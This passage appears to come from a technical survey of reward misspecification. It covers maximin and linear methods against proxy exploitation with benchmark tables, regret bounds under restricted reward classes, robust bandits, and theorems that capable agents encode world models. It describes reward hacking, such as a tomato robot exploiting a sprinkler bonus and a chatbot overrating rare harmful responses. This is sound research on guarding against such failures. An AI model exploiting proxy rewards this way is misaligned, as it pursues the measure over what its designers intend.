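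This changes what the worst reward function can penalise. In the full class, it can single out any state-action pair that the agent visits unusually often. In the linear class, it can penalise a change in behaviour only if the change shows up in the average of some feature. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features, the proxy and one other, and that the agent changes the average of the other feature by d standard deviations. Ignoring the limits on signs, the guaranteed improvement is

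ρg − √(1 − ρ²)·|d|.

With ρ = 0.5 and g = 2, the policy with χ² = 8 had a guarantee of −0.73. If d is 0.5, restricting the class of reward functions raises the guarantee to about 0.57. The agent can pursue the proxy further because it can visit unfamiliar states as long as the features stay near their usual averages.

To compute the worst weights, Liu and colleagues first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and then require non-negative weights on the transformed features. This differs from requiring non-negative weights on the original features, so the computed reward function may not be the exact worst case in the intended class.

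### Experiments with the maximin method

Liu and colleagues use the same five environments as the earlier work. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulations described above, there are three others:

- In the pandemic simulation, an agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, where all of them appear to be watered.
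- For the chatbot, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters provides the "true" reward.

The main baseline is ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm for applying the chi-squared penalty. A second version of ORPO uses the longer discriminator training. The table gives true rewards in their original units and worst-case returns in standard deviations. The reference policy's worst-case return is 0 because its g and χ² are both zero.

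| Environment and measure | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Maximin | Linear maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, true reward | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Traffic, worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic, true reward | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Pandemic, worst case | 0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 | −680,000 |
| Diabetes, true reward (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
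| Diabetes, worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes, true reward | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Tomatoes, worst case | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Chatbot, true reward | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| Chatbot, worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

The maximin method produces the trained policy with the best worst-case return in every environment except the tomato world. There, ORPO with longer training looks better, but the comparison leaves out unseen situations, where ORPO spends more time. Including them would reverse the order only if the worst possible reward in those situations were more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average. For the chatbot, a baseline that averaged five small reward models earned a true reward of 16.12, barely above the reference policy's.

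Every worst-case return in the table is below zero, the reference policy's return. An exact maximin policy could not score below zero, because it could always copy the reference policy, so training did not find the optimum. In traffic, the maximin policy's proxy gain is 3.6, so a positive guarantee would require a χ² below about 14, but the policy's worst-case return corresponds to a χ² of about 80,000. The maximin policies earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, but the theorem does not explain this.

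The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. The table uses values between 0.3 and 0.9, which Liu and colleagues chose because they gave the best worst-case returns. They also report results for all nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in every environment except the chatbot. The maximin policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of these 36 cases. ORPO did so in 15 when it used the matching penalties, though those penalties covered only a narrow range of strengths. At an assumed correlation of 0.1, which should be a cautious choice, the maximin policy did worse than the reference policy in all four environments, probably because training and the estimates of w were imperfect.

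The linear method comes closer to a guarantee. When the worst case is taken only over reward functions that are weighted sums of the proxy's features, the method's worst-case return is 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation, while every other trained policy's is negative. The other environments have no suitable list of features. With a single feature, for instance, every reward function with a positive weight is perfectly correlated with the proxy, so there is nothing to guard against.

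These guarantees disappear if the list of features is wrong. With the features of the true reward instead, the linear method's worst-case return falls to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic simulation. In the latter, the worst reward function puts most of its weight on political cost, which the proxy left out. A designer could add candidate features to such a test and use the resulting weights to find gaps in the proxy.

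### Small average errors and large regret

A designer who learns the proxy from data may know its average error instead of its correlation with the true reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a small average error ensures low regret. They average the error |r̂ − r| between the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r over a data distribution D, then divide by the range of r. They scale regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

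They call D safe for an error ε and a regret L if every r̂ with average error at most ε leads only to optimal policies with regret below L. If D gives every state and action a positive probability, some ε is small enough to make it safe. A sufficient condition is

ε < (L/√2) · D_min · (1 − γ)(V_max − V_min)/(r_max − r_min),

where D_min is the smallest probability in D, and V_max and V_min are the values of the best and worst policies. The last factor is at most 1. With 10,000 state-action pairs, all equally likely, and L = 0.1, ε must therefore be below about 0.000007. This condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

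For a fixed ε, D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the states and actions that policy visits have a total probability below ε under D. To prove this, let r̂ equal the true reward everywhere except on those states and actions, where it assigns the maximum reward. Its average error is below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under r̂. By the same argument, if the data rarely covers what the proxy's best policy does, some reward functions within ε of the proxy make that policy very bad.

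A chatbot can give a harmful answer in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 101 such styles, at least one makes up less than 1% of any data set, so no data distribution is safe for an error of 1%. More generally, Fluri and colleagues prove that every data distribution is unsafe for an error of ε if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely different states and actions. They caution that this is a worst-case result, because it ignores how likely training is to produce the harmful reward function.

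Penalising departures from a reference policy helps only partly. A small enough ε ensures less regret than the reference policy has, provided that D covers everything, the reference policy minimises the penalty, and that policy is not optimal for the penalised true reward. But for a fixed ε and any fixed penalty strength, D is unsafe if it gives too little probability to the behaviour of some deterministic worst policy. The threshold for unsafety is lower than without a penalty, because r̂ must now overrate that behaviour by enough to outweigh the penalty. A similar result holds for learning from human comparisons with a KL penalty, if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

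Suppose that ε is 0.01 and a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million. The learned reward can then overrate it by up to 10,000. For a policy that always gives this response, a KL penalty of strength 1 is about 14 and a penalty of √χ² is about 1,000. Both are much smaller than 10,000, so neither prevents the policy from being chosen.

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty can stop the agent from exploiting this error because its strength depends on the proxy's standard deviation, which the error alone raises to about 10. The penalty for the bad response then rises to about 10,000, enough to cancel the gain. But the designer has to know the standard deviation and also the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which the error reduces to almost zero. As with the rare errors in the previous section, a sample of 100,000 responses would probably miss the bad one, so both estimates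 would look normal and the penalty would be far too weak.

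## What restricting the class gains and costs

Assuming that a proxy correlates with the true reward, or that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, makes the reward class smaller. Restricting the class never increases minimax regret. If R′ is a subset of R, each policy's worst-case regret over R′ is at most its worst-case regret over R, so the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve is also no larger for R′. The same proof works for exploration and learning procedures.

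### Leaving out one reward function

The table shows what happens in the running example when the designer leaves out one of the three reward functions. The numbers in brackets are worst-case regrets.

| Class | Best single option | Best mixture | Regret of the mixture if the omitted function is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r1, r2, r3} | B (0.5) | A 33%, B 67% (0.33) | – |
| {r1, r2} | A (0.3) | A 70%, C 30% (0.21) | 1 under r3 |
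| {r1, r3} | B (0.5) | A 33%, B 67% (0.33) | 0.17 under r2 |
| {r2, r3} | B (0.1) | B 91%, C 9% (0.09) | 0.52 under r1 |

Dropping r3 lowers the guaranteed regret from 0.33 to 0.21, or from 0.5 to 0.3 without randomisation. But A and C both get no reward under r3, so if r3 is true, the agent's regret is 1, the largest possible. Dropping r1 lowers the guaranteed regret by twice as much, and if r1 is true, the agent's regret is about half as large, so the improvement in the bound is a poor guide to the risk of dropping a reward function.

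Whether to drop r3 depends on how likely it is. If r3 has probability p, the mixture for {r1, r2} has an expected regret of at most 0.21(1 − p) + p, which is below 1/3 if p is below about 16%.

Dropping r2 does not change the minimax regret, because the least favourable prior assigns it zero probability. More generally, for any finite class and randomised policies, removing some reward functions leaves the minimax regret unchanged exactly when some least favourable prior assigns zero probability to all of them.

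A designer can therefore discard most of a class without lowering the minimax regret. The class of all mixtures of r1, r2 and r3 is infinite, but restricting it to {r1, r3} leaves the minimax regret at 1/3. The reductions in exploration described earlier came from classes that were finite or had few dimensions.

### When the true reward function is outside the class

Suppose the true reward function r is not in R′ but differs from some member r′ by at most η in every entry. The value of any policy then differs by at most Hη between the two. If π* is an optimal policy for r,

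Reg(π, r) = V(π*, r) − V(π, r)

≤ V(π*, r′) − V(π, r′) + 2Hη ≤ Reg(π, r′) + 2Hη.

A small error in the class therefore adds at most 2Hη to the guaranteed regret of a fixed policy. With 20 steps and η = 0.01, this adds at most 0.4 on a scale of 20. The factor of 2 is necessary. If r′ assigns 0.5 to two options and the true rewards are 0.5 − η and 0.5 + η, an agent that picks the worse option has zero regret under r′ but 2η under r.

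For a fixed policy, r only has to be close to a mixture of members of the class, because adding mixtures to the class doesn't change the policy's worst-case regret. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. This reward function differs by 0.5 from both r1 and r2 in one entry, but by only 0.05 from their equal mixture, so the guarantee of 0.21 for {r1, r2} rises to at most 0.31.

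If r is far from every mixture, the bound is useless. For example, even the nearest mixture of r1 and r2 differs from r3 by about 0.62 in some entry, which gives a bound of 0.21 + 1.23 = 1.44, while regret in this problem cannot exceed 1.

A learner can be more fragile than a fixed policy. Suppose an agent expects noiseless rewards from either r1 or r2, picks A and receives 0.95, a reward that neither function assigns to A. If the agent discards every hypothesis inconsistent with its observations, it has none left, even though r1 was nearly right.

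Kosoy points out a related danger for an AI system that learns what its user wants. A regret bound can apply if one of the system's hypotheses describes the user accurately. If the user is too complex for all of them, realizability fails and the bound no longer limits the regret. The system may then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to learn that it shouldn't. Replacing a system with a weaker one could therefore remove the guarantee that made the stronger one safe.

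She proposes a second criterion that should hold even when the user is too complex to model. It compares the agent with a fairly safe baseline policy up to some observable event, such as the arrival of a better AI system. After the event, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's standards. The agent's "dangerousness" is the value of starting with the baseline minus the value of starting with the agent. Suppose the agent earns 5 more than the baseline before the event but uses up resources, so that the best policy afterwards is worth 20 instead of 100. Its dangerousness is 80 − 5 = 75. Without the switch, the comparison could leave out lost opportunities that only a better system could use.

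Kosoy thinks low dangerousness may be achievable because the agent can check its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. The check doesn't require an accurate model of the user, and if the predictions fail, the agent can follow the baseline. One reason for doubt, she adds, is that even if the agent learns how the user answers a question, it can't be certain that no rebuttal would change the answer.

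### One procedure for two classes

Kosoy proposes requiring low regret on a small class and a weaker guarantee on a large one. In the running example, no policy is best for both {r1, r2} and the full class, but a compromise comes close on {r1, r2} and does much better under r3. Picking A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7 gives a worst-case regret of 0.214 on {r1, r2}, only 0.004 above the minimum, and lowers the regret under r3 from 1 to 0.57. This works because B is almost as good as a mixture of A and C under both r1 and r2, and much better under r3. Lowering the regret under r3 further raises the worst-case regret on {r1, r2} faster, by 0.05 for each reduction of 0.1.

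For agents that learn from noisy rewards, the trade-off can be much harsher. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) studies an agent that chooses among K options for T rounds and sees only the reward of the option it picks. Standard algorithms have a worst-case regret of about √(KT), whichever option is best. A company testing new strategies might prefer an especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. This means asking for a better guarantee on the subset of reward functions that favour one option.

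Let B_i be the bound on regret when option i is best. Lattimore proves that, up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a list of bounds if and only if every B_i is at least

min{T, Σ T/B_j},

where the sum runs over all the other options. If B₁ is the smallest bound, some other option must therefore have a bound of at least (K − 1)T/B₁. The table gives the bounds for 11 options and a million rounds, without constants, if the agent favours one option and treats the others alike.

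| Regret if the favoured option is best | Regret if another option is best |
|---|---|
| 3,162 | 3,162 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 |

The third row shows where the loss comes from. If the favoured option is best and the others are worse by 0.1, an agent with a regret of 100 can try the others only about 1,000 times in total, or 100 times each. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average of 100 tries is typically off by about 0.1, so the agent can't reliably distinguish an option 0.1 worse than the favourite from one 0.1 better. If one of the others is 0.1 better and the agent misses it, the agent loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

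The algorithm that achieves these bounds estimates each option's reward optimistically and subtracts a handicap of B_i/T. In the third row, the handicap is 0.0001 for the favoured option and 0.1 for the others. The constants in the theorem are large (8 for the lower bound and 252 for the upper), so the table shows only how the bounds scale. The trade-off also depends on noise, because an agent that could see exact rewards would need to try each option only once.

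Favouring one option raises the regret for the others far less if the agent sees the rewards of all options after every round. Lattimore cites an earlier result in which the agent gives each option i a prior weight ρ_i and has a regret of about √(T ln(1/ρ_i)) for that option. In the example, equal weights give a regret of about 1,550 for every option. Giving half the weight to one option and dividing the rest equally lowers the regret for that option to about 830 and raises it for the others to only about 1,730.

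Later work considers agents that see some context, such as a customer's history, before each choice. For these agents, restricting the reward class reduces the set of policies that could be optimal. With K options, T rounds and a finite policy class Π, the algorithm Exp4 has regret of about √(KT ln|Π|). For ten options and a million rounds, this is about 6,800 for 100 policies and 48,000 for 10¹⁰⁰ policies. A designer with a nested sequence of policy classes would like the regret to depend only on the smallest class that contains the best policy, without knowing which class that is.

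An agent that sees the rewards of all options can achieve this, according to *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019), but the usual methods have difficulty when it sees only the reward of its own choice, even with two classes. *Open Problem* (2020) posed the problem of whether any algorithm could do it in the second case. A weaker result, in which average regret tends to zero for every class that is learnable on its own, would also have counted as a solution. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a range of achievable trade-offs between the classes.

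*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a trade-off like Lattimore's for a different subset of problems. After each action, the agent also observes a variable with |Z| possible values, and in "benign" problems the action affects the reward only through this variable. An agent with |A| actions can achieve regret R₁ on benign problems and R₂ on all problems, up to logarithmic factors, if R₁ ≥ √(|Z|T), R₂ ≥ √(|A|T) and R₁R₂ ≥ |A|T.

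With 1,000 actions, ten values and a million rounds, the lowest possible regret is about 3,200 on benign problems and 32,000 on the full class of problems. An agent with a regret of 3,200 on benign problems has a regret bound of about 316,000 on the full class, ten times the lowest possible.

### Hypotheses that leave some outcomes open

A designer can also keep the number of hypotheses manageable by making each one less specific. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) develops this approach for cases where realizability is doubtful, especially when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. If Alice uses a strategy that has low regret against every member of H, her strategy may lie outside H, which would make Bob's assumption about her false.

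In a robust bandit problem, a hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each option. In each round, the agent picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The reward is a known function of the option and the outcome. A hypothesis therefore gives a set of possible expected rewards for each option, and the adversary can change the expected reward within the true hypothesis's set from round to round.

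This regret uses a weaker benchmark than ordinary regret. It compares the agent's reward with the maximin value of the true hypothesis, which is the most that someone who knew the hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee. Suppose the true hypothesis gives option X a success rate between 0.4 and 0.7 and option Y a success rate of exactly 0.5. The maximin value is 0.5, so an agent that always picks Y has zero regret by this standard. If X's success rate is 0.7, the agent's ordinary regret is 0.2 per round.

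Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a linear case. Options are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the option to the average outcome. For example, if the option is a delivery route and the outcome is its speed and noise, a hypothesis could determine the average speed from the route's features and leave the noise open. A technical condition also rules out equations whose solutions are nearly tangent to the edge of the outcome ball.

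Their simpler algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Keep an ellipsoid that describes which combinations of option and average outcome seem possible so far.
2. If some option has no possible outcome in the ellipsoid, pick it in order to learn about it. Otherwise, pick the option with the best worst case among the outcomes that seem possible.
3. Play this option for the whole block and average the outcomes.
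4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid in that direction.

The worst case in step 2 is optimistic, because the agent considers only outcomes like those it has already seen. If the adversary never produces a certain kind of bad outcome, the agent doesn't need to learn that it is possible. If the adversary does produce one, the average eventually falls outside the ellipsoid, which the agent then enlarges. Each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n blocks cause one. Each of these blocks can lose up to about n in reward, and each of the others loses about √n. The total is about n log n + T/√n, so setting n = T^(2/3) gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

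A refined version stops a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, and has regret of about √T. For a million rounds, this is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the authors' notes on the earlier results. No algorithm can have a better rate in T, because ordinary linear bandit problems are a special case.

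Kosoy had already proved a √T bound for a larger class, but without an efficient algorithm. The new algorithm runs in polynomial time because the search for the best worst case reduces to a quadratic optimisation problem with a fixed number of constraints. Kosoy and Pathak prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex or the ball of options with a general polytope, or allowing a more complicated dependence on the hypothesis. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best option is easy for such an agent, but learning is still hard.

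The guarantees for robust bandits still require one of the hypotheses to be true. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it also guarantees less. A hypothesis that allows every outcome is always true, but its maximin value is only the most any option can earn if the worst outcome occurs in every round.

### What a rich class requires the agent to know

Restricting the class can let an agent know less about its environment, which becomes a disadvantage if the class is too small. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can achieve low regret on a rich class of goals only if its choices encode how the environment works.

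A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a goal might be to reach state s and take action a, then arrive in state s′ at the next step. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In the terms used so far, each goal is a reward function that equals 1 on success, although the reward depends on the history and not only on the current state and action.

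The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state and acts deterministically.
- For every goal of depth at most n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

Let p be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then compute an estimate p̂ with

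|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. It can take action a and then try to make the transition from s to s′ at most k times in N attempts, or take a different action b and then try to make the transition more than k times. The first action shows which bet the agent has chosen. As k rises from 0 to N, a good agent switches from the second bet to the first near the median number of successes, which is close to Np.

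Suppose p is 0.3 and N is 10, which corresponds to a depth of 21. The probability of at most two successes is 0.38, and that of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 3, and the estimate is 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.4 might switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 0.6 times the alternative's 0.62. The estimate would then be 0.2, and its error of 0.1 is within the theorem's limit of 0.19.

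The bound on the error shrinks as the goals get deeper. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. The error can still be large relative to p when transitions are rare. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times p itself, so the agent may not have learned that the transition is possible.

One-step goals have no such implication. To reach a given set of states at the next step, an optimal agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get there. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that an optimal policy for one-step goals never rules out any value of the transition probability p between 0 and 1.

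Such a policy can still reveal which of two actions is more likely to reach a state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that an optimal deterministic policy for any single non-constant reward function on states contains S log A bits of information about the environment, if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. With S = 20 states and A = 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 real numbers.

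The theorem doesn't require competence at every goal of depth n, because its proof uses only about n of them for each transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that even simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one success and several failures in a row. If the probability of success is p = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.24). These two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32. With more questions of this kind, the error shrinks at a rate of log n/n. A designer could therefore remove nearly all goals from the class without reducing what the agent has to know.

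Richens and colleagues tested a similar method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The average error was still only 0.034 at a depth setting of 50 for agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, compared with 0.157 for agents trained on 500. These agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that one can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

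A more basic objection is to the assumption of uniform competence. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it violates the assumption at some sufficiently deep goal. They argue that real agents know some parts of their environment well and others badly, and that a worst case over all goals doesn't show this difference. The theorem still applies at any depth where the agent meets the assumption, but an imperfect agent can't be assumed to keep meeting it as the goals get deeper.

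Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, with goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. For an agent that passes, the error is at most of order 1/n + δ. In their experiments at n = 100, this gave a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. The new bound is better only for small δ and moderate n, because the term in δ doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. The test also requires the true transition probability or a reliable estimate of it, so it is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning about an unknown environment. They also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

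Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2, since an agent with δ = 1/2 could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing. He also extends it to agents that can't see the state, even if all states look the same to them. This works because the goals have no deadline, so moving at random eventually produces every attempt, and the agent has to be competent only at choosing the likelier bet. Success also depends on the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also make the theorem false.

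Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.
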